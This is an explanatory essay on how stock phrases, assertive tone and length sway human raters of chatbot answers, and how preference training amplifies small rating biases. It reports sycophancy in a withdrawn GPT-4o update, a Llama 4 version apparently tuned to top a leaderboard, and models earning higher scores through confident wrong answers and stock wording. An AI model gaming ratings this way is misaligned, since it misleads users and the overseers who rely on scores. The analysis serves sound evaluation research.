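# How stock phrases sway human raters of AI answers, and how structured scoring reduces the effect

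## How people grade AI answers, and what it means to game them

Developers of AI chatbots ask people to grade their models' answers, and they use the grades to train new models and to decide which ones to release. The person doing the grading, the rater, seldom has time to check every claim in an answer. Raters therefore lean on signs of quality that they can see at a glance, and some of those signs are stock phrases: familiar wordings that people associate with good answers and that anyone can add without improving the content. (Hiring researchers know a close relative of the problem, the rehearsed answer in a job interview.)

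Suppose a user asks whether an item is back at its old price after a shop raises the price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. One answer reads, "No. It now costs 4% less. A price of 100 goes up to 120, and 20% off 120 leaves 96." Another reads, "Great question! There are several key factors to consider here. From a pricing perspective, the two adjustments are symmetrical and offset one another, so the item returns to its original price. That said, always check for rounding." The second answer is wrong, but a rater rushing through many pairs of answers may prefer it because it sounds knowledgeable about pricing and because the rater would have to redo the arithmetic to spot the mistake.

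### Choosing and scoring

Most grading takes one of two forms. In the first, pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena* describes a public website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Some researchers allow a tie, and others ask how strong the preference is, with options from "A much better" to "B much better".

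In an absolute rating, the rater gives a single answer a number. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers rate overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Absolute ratings can show that two answers are both bad, whereas a pairwise vote produces a winner regardless. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, a problem that pairwise votes avoid. Hosking and colleagues combined the two methods by showing two answers together and collecting a separate score for each, because earlier work had found that raters agree best when they see several outputs at once. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 18,750 absolute ratings (25 for each of 750 answers) and 12,500 pairwise judgments.

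Votes need a further step before they become a ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out the usual one, a Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each AI model a strength β, chosen so that the predicted results fit the recorded votes as closely as possible, where the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that is stronger by 1 has about a 73% chance. The formula doesn't include the voter's reason, so a model's rating rises as much when it wins by sounding right as when it wins by being right.

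### The raters, and what happens to their scores

Arena's voters are volunteers. Researchers often recruit crowdworkers through platforms such as Prolific, and AI companies increasingly hire professionals. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe startups that contract with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reports that rates for a civil rights attorney run up to $400 an hour and that experts make up 30% of Prolific's participants.

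One such operation became public in September 2026, when *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. The project employs hundreds of contractors, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* reports that the contractor sums up in a sentence what the user wanted, compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the expected behaviour, and scores each answer on an absolute scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

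Working conditions can push raters towards shortcuts. A contractor who spoke to Bianet for *Humans in the machine* said that the client had sharply cut the time for each task and didn't pay for work that ran over. Another, in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. These individual accounts don't show how common careless grading is. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters passed the usual test of attention. When the researchers slipped in a response to a different question, raters marked it below the response next to it over 97% of the time. Even so, factual errors affected the overall scores much less than refusals to answer did. Raters seem able to read carefully and still skip fact-checking, which takes more effort.

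Developers use the scores in preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers people chose, either directly or through a reward model (a second model that learns to predict which answer raters will prefer). Ranking sites turn the same kind of choice into benchmarks. Companies also consult user reactions before a launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving a candidate model to a small number of users and monitoring their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage.

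### When a higher score counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a score without raising the target quality, which is what the score is supposed to measure. This definition can't be applied until someone states the target. In the pricing example, the second answer won by gaming if the target is correctness, but it may have won fairly, despite its bad arithmetic, if the target is a pleasant tone.

Some graders are meant to judge tone. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters compared answers to coding prompts on clarity, tone, fit with the user's way of working and similar qualities, and were explicitly told not to judge correctness. Project Lily is similar. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, its reviewers check whether an answer addresses the question and mark down "AI-speak", patronising tones, emojis and flattery,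 but they do not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. A stock phrase should therefore lower the score. An answer in restrained prose with a subtle error could earn a 7 under those instructions, and that would not be gaming. It would become a problem if someone later took the 7 as evidence that the answer was true.

The definition of gaming doesn't require intent, though gaming is sometimes deliberate. In 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. The technology blogger Goedecke recounts that it reached second place; the version that replaced it ranked 32nd. Surge AI, a company that sells rating work and so competes with free votes, contends that Meta had tuned the first version specifically to dominate the leaderboard.

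In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was unintentionally sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals used in training. It later concluded that this change, combined with others, had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers, whose judgments did not depend on user approval, reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users in the trial liked it, then began withdrawing the model within days. Since user approval had helped both to shape the model and to clear it for release, the trial was poorly suited to catching a fault that users enjoyed.

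### Taste or error

A vote for the better-sounding answer is not necessarily a mistake. Li and colleagues write on Arena's site that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". They offer a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, but concede that what counts as a confounder (a feature that distorts the comparison) is partly a matter of interpretation. A numbered list, for example, makes a recipe easier to follow, so a cook who votes for it is reporting a real benefit.

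There is also evidence that outsiders are poorly placed to overrule a user's taste. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people chatted with bots and rated how similar each bot's style was to their own. Their ratings correlated strongly with how much they liked the conversation, while third parties' ratings of similarity correlated only weakly. This is suggestive at most, because liking a conversation may have made the bot's style seem more similar. Overruling taste is harder still in fiction. Liu argues in *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?* that readers want conflicting things from it, so there is no hidden common standard to find. But Liu also doubts that the average person can judge such writing reliably, which weakens the case for deferring to users' taste.

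Surge AI, a critic of popular voting, describes an Arena vote for an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan holds as much as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the other has 117, so a difference in taste can't justify the vote if the user wanted to bake a cake. Surge's headline figure, that its staff disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes, is weaker evidence. Two parties choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so at face value the figure means the votes don't help predict which answer Surge's staff would prefer. That is hard to reconcile with other data. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which draws on 50,769 decisive votes, finds that wins for the more effective answer outnumber wins for the merely longer or more flattering one by about 2.5 to 1, though flattery still earns a small reward. Prolific has an interest in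 the result because it supplies raters, and language models scored the content of the conversations, but people voting on surface features alone would not produce that ratio.

Goedecke distinguishes people who ask a question to compare replies, and may fall for a polished one, from people debugging code, who end up with whichever model fixes the bug. Both preferences are sincere, but they are based on different criteria. A practical way to tell whether a vote reflects error or taste is to point out the mistake to the rater and ask again. Almost nobody would stand by the wrong answer about the price, so the first vote was an error by the rater's own standards. Had both answers been correct, a rater could know everything about them and still prefer the warmer one as a matter of taste. That preference belongs in the score if the people running the grading have decided to score warmth. They need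 to decide before the votes come in, because afterwards they could attribute any result to either error or taste.

### Agreement, and why it is not enough

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters, or when the same rater scores the same answers on another day. Validity is how well the scores track the target quality or predict a later outcome. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that random error reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes scores in a consistent direction, reduces validity.

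The simplest way to check raters' reliability is to have them repeat the task. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs of answers in two separate sessions and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Random choices would match about 50% of the time. Participants repeated their choice more often when they had first rated an answer "much better" rather than "slightly better" (73.9% against 58.6%), but with so few comparisons, that gap could easily be due to chance.

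Between raters, the plainest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It came close to 80% among the human raters in *TaP* (2025), who could choose either answer or a tie. The weakness of the measure is that some agreement happens by accident, and more of it when one verdict is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say that two raters, A and B, each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

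| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A fails | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 answers, so observed agreement is 0.75. Now suppose that each rater had handed out the same number of passes blindly. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both would fail it with probability 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which makes chance agreement 0.60. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the raters actually covered:

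κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two raters agree 75% of the time, but their kappa is below 0.5.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most answers, if nearly all the answers pass. This matters for AI answers because most are now good enough to pass. If, out of 100 answers, both raters pass 90 and each alone passes 5 more, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero. Some researchers prefer coefficients that are less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 and obtained values from 0.64 for spotting factual errors to 0.94 for spotting refusals. For the table above, AC1 would be 0.58, while kappa is 0.375, so comparing figures from two studies requires checking which coefficient each one used.

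Researchers usually compare scores on a scale using Pearson's correlation coefficient (r), which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores constant differences in severity, so if rater B always gives one point less than rater A, the correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers, and one version counts differences in severity as disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with missing scores, many raters and different kinds of scale.

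These coefficients measure agreement between raters, not validity. If every rater is fooled by the confident answer about the price, they agree completely and are all wrong. A shared liking for stock phrases is a systematic error that can raise agreement. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people still assume it does, since reliability is much easier to measure. The rule also needs care when the goal is to measure taste. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 ratings per answer because several answers to an open-ended question may be equally good, and in that case a wide spread of scores can accurately reflect how people differ.

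Asking for separate scores does not solve the problem either. When Hosking and colleagues inserted responses written for other questions, raters' bad overall impression led them to mark these responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Prolific asks its raters for four separate judgments and an overall winner, and finds that a single factor accounts for 65% of the variance across all five.

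Testing validity requires a standard from outside the group of raters. Hosking and his co-authors checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the results with the crowdworkers' marks. They admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, the comparison showed that the crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and more of them in answers with an assertive tone, which no agreement statistic could have shown.

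## Which wordings raise scores, and by how much

Individual words seem to have only a small effect on raters. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked people to choose between two versions of a scientific abstract, one with more of the words that chatbots overuse. That version won 52.4% of the votes, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Tone, length and labels that name a text's author appear to matter more. Many experiments change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell how much a stock phrase raises scores by itself.

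### Words that chatbots overuse

Juzek and Ward found the words by comparing two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2. Llama Base has only learned to continue text, while Llama Instruct has also had preference training and some other tuning. They gave both models the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and had them write the rest. Llama Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for Llama Base. It used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for Llama Base.

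Each word's score was its percentage increase divided by 1,000, so "nuanced", which rose by more than 8,300%, counts for about 8.3 points. The scores are somewhat noisy. For example, "radar" scored highly because a few abstracts were about radar, and Llama Instruct's text stayed on that topic while Llama Base's drifted off it.

For the experiment, GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct generated 500 new abstracts from each set. The researchers discarded versions shorter than 90 or longer than 110 words, as well as any containing a notorious word such as "delve" or "realm", which raters might recognise as a sign of machine writing. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring remaining versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps, substituting a runner-up where lengths didn't match. The versions rich in overused words averaged 7.2 points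 and 105 words, while the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

The 400 recruits, 90% of them from Africa, came from countries in the Global South where English is an official or common language, because AI companies often hire raters there. Each judged 20 of the pairs, along with five items that tested attention and command of English. The analysis excluded nearly half of the recruits, mostly for missing an instruction, hidden in the middle of a text, to click the left button. That left 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

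Juzek and Ward call the resulting 52.4% highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats all 4,039 votes as independent. The votes aren't independent, because each person cast up to 20, and a few people with strong tastes or a few odd pairs could move the total. The researchers also fit a second model that allows for this, but they tested whether the preference differed from 0%, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The figures they report for that model imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

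The experiment can't distinguish a small effect from none, but it makes a large one unlikely, since the same standard error gives a plausible range of roughly 49% to 55.5%. That range probably overstates the effect of wording in ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately picked the most extreme versions out of hundreds. Two ordinary answers to the same question would differ much less in vocabulary.

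The raters may also have been responding to something other than wording. A strict test would use matched pairs, meaning two answers that differ only in wording. Llama instead wrote each version afresh from the keywords, so one version of an abstract might also have been better organised or reported a clearer result. Juzek and Ward checked the pairs for such differences and found no clear pattern, but they do not rule them out.

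### When a phrase gives the machine away

The richer version won only 46.6% of the votes in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. A single "nuanced" adds so many points that those pairs also had the widest gaps, so the versions with the most chatbot vocabulary were the ones that lost. Juzek and Ward suspect that raters noticed the word and held it against the text, but they want more data before relying on that explanation. They are right to be cautious, because the pattern rests on about eight pairs and was noticed after the fact.

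Juzek and Ward found something similar in an earlier experiment, described in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). They had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with at least three words from a list of 21 that it overuses and one with none. They recruited 201 people in India and collected 607 usable votes on 30 pairs. Overall, raters chose the versions without these words slightly more often, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.174). In half of the pairs, the version with the overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, and raters chose the other version about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

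Juzek and Ward point out a flaw in this design. Forcing ChatGPT to use "surpasses" in an abstract that isn't about one thing surpassing another will make the abstract worse, and raters would be right to mark it down. But that problem affected both halves of the set, so it doesn't easily explain why only the "delve" openings lost. The result is easier to explain if raters recognized "delve" as a word ChatGPT uses. By 2024 people were joking online about ChatGPT and "delve", and the researchers suspect that their participants, many of them probably young and interested in technology, had heard the jokes.

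There is good evidence that raters think less of a text once they believe a machine wrote it, so an answer would probably lose votes if they recognised a phrase in it as machine-made. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them, and 556 people chose whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better fitted the named style. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels, and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's work appeared under Queneau's name.

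The passages were identical in all three conditions, so the difference of 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels came from the labels alone. The corresponding difference in the 2025 experiment on overused words, between 52.4% and 47.6%, is 4.8 points. The tasks were too different for the ratio to mean much, and part of the label effect may be due to Queneau's fame, because the human label named him and his translator, while the other named GPT-4. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels and got a similar pattern, but only with AI models as judges. Still, *Label Effects*, by Sun, Wu and colleagues, also found that people trusted the same information more when it was labeled as human-written, and its eye-tracking data indicate that people relied heavily on the label.

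On this account, "delve" loses votes because it marks a text as machine-written. The penalty should therefore be smaller when people grade AI answers, since raters usually know that a machine wrote all of them and the word doesn't set one apart from another. The instructions in the 2025 experiment mentioned only "research summaries", so participants could suspect that a machine had written one version but not the other. Some penalty may remain even when raters know the source, because they can also dislike a phrase for being overused.

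A model's reputation can influence scores too. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 people worked with a chatbot on three tasks after reading a description that was accurate, overstated how advanced the model was, or understated it. Before they started, those who had read the overstated description rated the chatbot's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who had read the understated one. Using the chatbot narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even though the quality of the finished work depended on the model people had used and not on the description. People were rating a whole model after a session, so the numbers don't apply to single answers, but the results do support Chatbot Arena's practice of hiding the models' names.

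### A confident tone

Tone is harder to hide. Hosking and colleagues studied it by adding an instruction that the raters never saw. It told a model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or else to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and another marked whether each contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the share marked as containing a factual error was as follows:

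| Tone of the answers | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two columns run in opposite directions. As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. For cautious answers the crowdworkers' rate was more than half of the researchers' rate, but for assertive answers it was less than a tenth. (The comparison is between rates, so it doesn't show whether both groups marked the same answers.)

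The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the job paid £0.60 per pair of answers, twice the rate for giving overall scores. But the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, too little time to look up many facts.

Some of the figures are unreliable. The researchers themselves checked only about 60 answers for each of the five styles they tried, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The drop in the crowdworkers' marks from 4.3% to 2.2% also reflects only a handful of answers out of about 300. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is more convincing, and it fits a wider pattern in the data. The more assertive people judged an answer to be, the fewer errors crowdworkers reported in it, whether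 or not the model had been given an instruction about tone.

The effect on overall scores is less clear. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more confident. The hidden instructions give slightly better evidence of the effect of tone because they changed it deliberately. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores only slightly, while asking for caution produced the lowest-rated answers, so sounding unsure seems to lower scores more than sounding confident raises them.

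Even that may not be an effect of tone alone, because the instructions also changed what the answers contained. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is penalizing it for not answering the question. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how scores would change if someone removed only "perhaps" and "it may be" from a finished answer.

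### What length and falsehood cost

Wording can influence a score more when raters penalize mistakes lightly, and untrained raters can penalize them very lightly. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual errors or mistakes typical of English learners. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Some of the errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented practice called Floga, which combines yoga with playing the flute.

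A pool of 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, with the option of calling a tie. A group of 20 people whom the researchers call experts judged a sample of the same pairs. The votes went into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model on a wider scale. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and one that leads another by 400 points has an expected score of about 91% against it, with a tie counting as half a win. Five of the 12 ended up as follows:

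| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers tended to prefer an answer with several major errors to a correct answer half as long. The flawed answer had an expected score of 58% among crowdworkers and 31% among experts. When both answers were about 100 words long, crowdworkers favoured the correct one, but its expected score was only 59%, compared with 83% among experts.

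The experts each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowdworkers could submit a vote after 20 seconds. The experts' advantage in judging facts could therefore come from education or from taking more time. Their ratings are also rough, because they judged just 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. By these ratings, both groups still favored length, with the longer correct answer having an expected score of about two-thirds against the shorter one. Wu and Aji also counted choices directly and found that both groups preferred longer answers, though the experts did so less strongly.

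That preference may be reasonable, because a 100-word answer can include useful details that a 50-word answer has to leave out. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until answers became repetitive, as we would expect if people valued the extra information.

Most stock phrases add words, so their effect on scores is hard to separate from the effect of length. In the example of the shop that raises and then cuts its price, "Great question! There are several key factors to consider here" adds ten words before the answer begins. If raters prefer the version with that opening, they may be rewarding the phrase or the length. Formatting causes the same problem when a stock heading such as "Key takeaways" comes with a bulleted list. The adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena's site doesn't solve this, because a correction for length treats an empty sentence the same as a useful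 one of equal length. The 2025 experiment by Juzek and Ward avoided the problem by keeping the lengths almost equal, which may be one reason the effect it found was so small.

### Fiction that sounds literary

In fiction, the stock phrase is often an image. *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* quotes a story by a DeepSeek model, which was asked for something a leading magazine of very short fiction might accept. The story began, "The morning her shadow began unspooling from her feet", and later compared the shadow, by then under the kitchen table, to a snake made of smoke.

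Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* uses sentences like this one to develop a theory of bad taste. It borrows from the blogger Nostalgebraist the idea of an "eyeball kick", a flashy image that grabs the reader's attention at once. These sentences attach something abstract to something that can be touched, and draw on a short list of words such as "echo", "whisper" and "heartbeat". In another of the essay's examples, a boy's laughter is kept in a jar, and the jar breaks. Such a line sounds literary until the reader asks what it means. The essay supposes that raters with little training rewarded these lines and that the models then learned to produce them.

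This is commentary, with well-chosen examples but no measurements. The closest thing to a test is the unlabelled part of Haverals and Martin's experiment, in which people chose GPT-4's passages over Queneau's 55.3% of the time. But those readers were judging how well a passage fitted a style such as "Cockney" or "Sonnet". GPT-4 was simply told to write in that style, whereas Queneau was free to play with it, so we can't infer from the vote whose writing people enjoyed more. The researchers also didn't design the comparison to test trained readers against untrained ones.

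It therefore remains unclear whether experts in literature would resist these images. The theory in Astral Codex Ten concerns exposure rather than expertise, and holds that the tricks please almost everyone at first but become irritating with repetition. One writer quoted there thinks ten samples are enough to recognise the style of R1, a DeepSeek model. If the theory is right, raters' tastes should change as they work. A rater might reward the shadow under the table in the first story and be tired of such images by the fiftieth. Something similar may have happened with "delve". Comparing raters' early scores with their later ones would be an easy way to check. The essay also expresses doubt that sophisticated readers get more pleasure from their art than other people do, so it gives no simple reason to rely on expert raters.

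The same essay quotes a Kenyan writer who recalls preparing for the composition paper at the end of primary school, which was marked out of 40. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and memorised lists of "wow words", so that they could write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". This is one person's memory, with no comparison of marks for essays with and without the proverbs, but it shows that teachers believed in the phrases enough to drill children in them for years. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the markers, too, had limited English and were easily impressed. Markers with hundreds of scripts to read might also have rewarded the phrases for lack of time.

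### Why raters might favour these wordings

One possible explanation is that people mistake ease of reading for quality, but the evidence is mixed. In the ratings collected by Wu and Aji, grammatical mistakes lowered an answer's score with crowdworkers by 76 points, slightly more than several major falsehoods did. Such mistakes slow readers down, but they also suggest a careless author, and either could explain the lower scores. Hosking and colleagues tested the idea more directly by telling models to write either in short, simple words or in long, technical ones. The complex answers received slightly higher scores for quality, the opposite of what we would expect if ease of reading were what mattered. However, the simple version was meant to sound as if the model were talking to a child, and adults may have disliked that even if it was easier to read.

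Raters may also favor words that are familiar to them, even when those words are long and hard to read. Juzek and Ward note that almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, and that the people hired to rate answers tend to be young. The words may simply be ones that this generation likes. Journalists have suggested that raters in countries such as Nigeria rewarded "delve" because it is ordinary English there. Juzek and Ward searched collections of text from different varieties of English and found no sign that the overused words were especially common in any variety, although most of the collections held only about a million words. Neither of their experiments compared raters who use the words with raters who don't. Familiarity could raise or lower scores, depending on whether a rater first saw "delve" in a textbook or in a joke about ChatGPT.

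Hosking and colleagues' misplaced responses gave a more direct test of the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours judgments about particular qualities. Raters' bad impression of the responses' relevance spread to their judgments of factual accuracy. That doesn't show that a stock phrase can create a good impression that spreads in the same way. The results on assertive tone are consistent with this, but a simpler explanation would also fit: people believe a confident speaker and don't bother to check.

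That simpler idea is a form of substitution, in which raters judge the wording because judging the content would take too long. Juzek and Ward proposed it in 2024 to explain the overused words, with hurried and badly paid raters in mind. They could not test it in their experiments, because they paid raters about $15 an hour and did not vary the time pressure between them. They recognise that hurried, badly paid working conditions would be hard to recreate ethically.

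Two other results are relevant to substitution but don't settle the question. Hosking and colleagues had one group look for errors before giving an overall score, while a separate group gave only the overall score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely, as we would expect if checking makes people rely less on impressions. But those raters may just have wanted their overall score to agree with the boxes they had ticked. Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers to judge accuracy as a separate question. Short answers full of major errors still scored 955, against 963 for short correct ones, so asking about accuracy was not enough to make people check it.

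An experiment can test for substitution by making the answers easier to check. Suppose that half of the raters in the price example see a note saying that the item now costs 96, and the other half see only the two answers. If raters were relying on "There are several key factors to consider here" instead of doing the arithmetic, the phrase should lose most of its effect on those who see the note. If its effect stayed the same, raters would have to be favoring it for some other reason, such as simply liking it.

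## How training turns a slight preference into a habit

A wording that wins 52.4% of votes hardly affects any single comparison. It can have a much larger effect on a model trained on those votes, because training pushes the model toward that wording every time it could appear.

### From votes to a training signal

OpenAI describes a typical training sequence in its account of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Its developers start with a model that has only learned to continue text and fine-tune it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then answers prompts, the developers score the answers using several reward signals, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

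Human votes can enter this process through a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward. Developers commonly fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula that Chatbot Arena uses to rank models, with the rewards of two answers replacing the strengths of two models. If one answer gets a share p of the votes, the formula implies that its reward is higher than the other's by ln(p / (1 − p)). A preference of 52.4% gives a difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. A preference of 75% would give 1.10, more than eleven times as much.

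If developers trained a model only to maximise this number, it would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, however narrow that answer's lead. It might also drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity to maximise becomes

average reward − β × KL.

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved. It is the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the trained model might give, so it is zero if nothing has changed. β sets the strength of the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same objective but uses β for the inverse, so a larger value in its formulas means a weaker penalty. Direct preference optimisation,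 which Meta used for Llama 3, is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model.

### Working out the amplification

Suppose a model can word an answer in two ways that are equally good, and raters slightly prefer one of them. The starting model uses the preferred wording with probability q, and the trained model uses it with probability p. If the reward difference is Δ, the model's objective is, apart from a constant,

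pΔ − β [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The best value of p is the one at which a small change in either direction gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^(Δ/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred wording by e^(Δ/β). For a 52.4% preference, with Δ = 0.096, the results are as follows:

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Wording used in 1% of answers rises to | Wording used in 50% of answers rises to |
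|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 3% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6% | 87% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 55% | 99% |

A wording that raters barely prefer goes from one in a hundred of the starting model's answers to more than half after training with the weakest penalty.

The formula amplifies good preferences too. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a correct answer had an expected score of 59% among crowdworkers against an equally long one with several major errors. That is a reward difference of 0.364, and at β = 0.05 training would multiply the odds of the correct answer by about 1,450. So training doesn't inherently favour style over substance. But a model can act on the preference for correct answers only if it can work out what is correct, whereas it can add a stock phrase to any answer. Training would amplify a reward from any source in the same way, including a score from a written rubric.

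A reward model can also magnify a preference without any training. In a method called best-of-N, the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If a phrase appears in 10% of answers and raises their reward even slightly, the best of 16 will contain it 81% of the time, provided the answers would otherwise earn the same reward. This holds even if the increase is far smaller than 0.096.

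### What the calculation assumes

Above all, these figures assume that the reward model recovers the raters' preference exactly, but it has to learn that preference from a limited number of votes. Distinguishing 52.4% from an even split takes about 1,700 independent votes on pairs that differ in the wording. A reward model trained on fewer could miss the preference, exaggerate it or learn the opposite. It could also attribute the preference to something that tends to accompany the wording, such as length.

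The rating experiment behind the 52.4% figure is compatible with a preference anywhere from roughly 49% to 55.5%. At β = 0.05, the lower figure would cut the odds of the wording by more than half, and the upper one would multiply them by 83. Because the exponential magnifies small measurement errors as well as small preferences, a developer can't use the experiment to predict what training on such votes would do.

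A slight average preference can also come from a few raters with a strong one. If 4.8% of raters always chose the version with more overused words and everyone else chose at random, that version would win 52.4% of the votes. The reward difference would be 0.096, the same as if every rater slightly preferred that version. A model trained with a weak penalty would then write for everyone in a style that only about one rater in twenty cared about.

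Training may not reach the end point the formula describes. Shapira and colleagues note that common training algorithms approximate it only when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. They also show that with many possible answers, rather than two, the average reward doesn't always predict whether a trait will spread. When the penalty is weak, a few rare answers with very high rewards can dominate, so a trait that scores worse on average may still spread.

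The table's β values mean little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The abstracts behind the 52.4% figure differed in many words at once, so the multipliers apply to a whole style of writing and can't predict the frequency of "nuanced" or any other single word.

### Words before and after training

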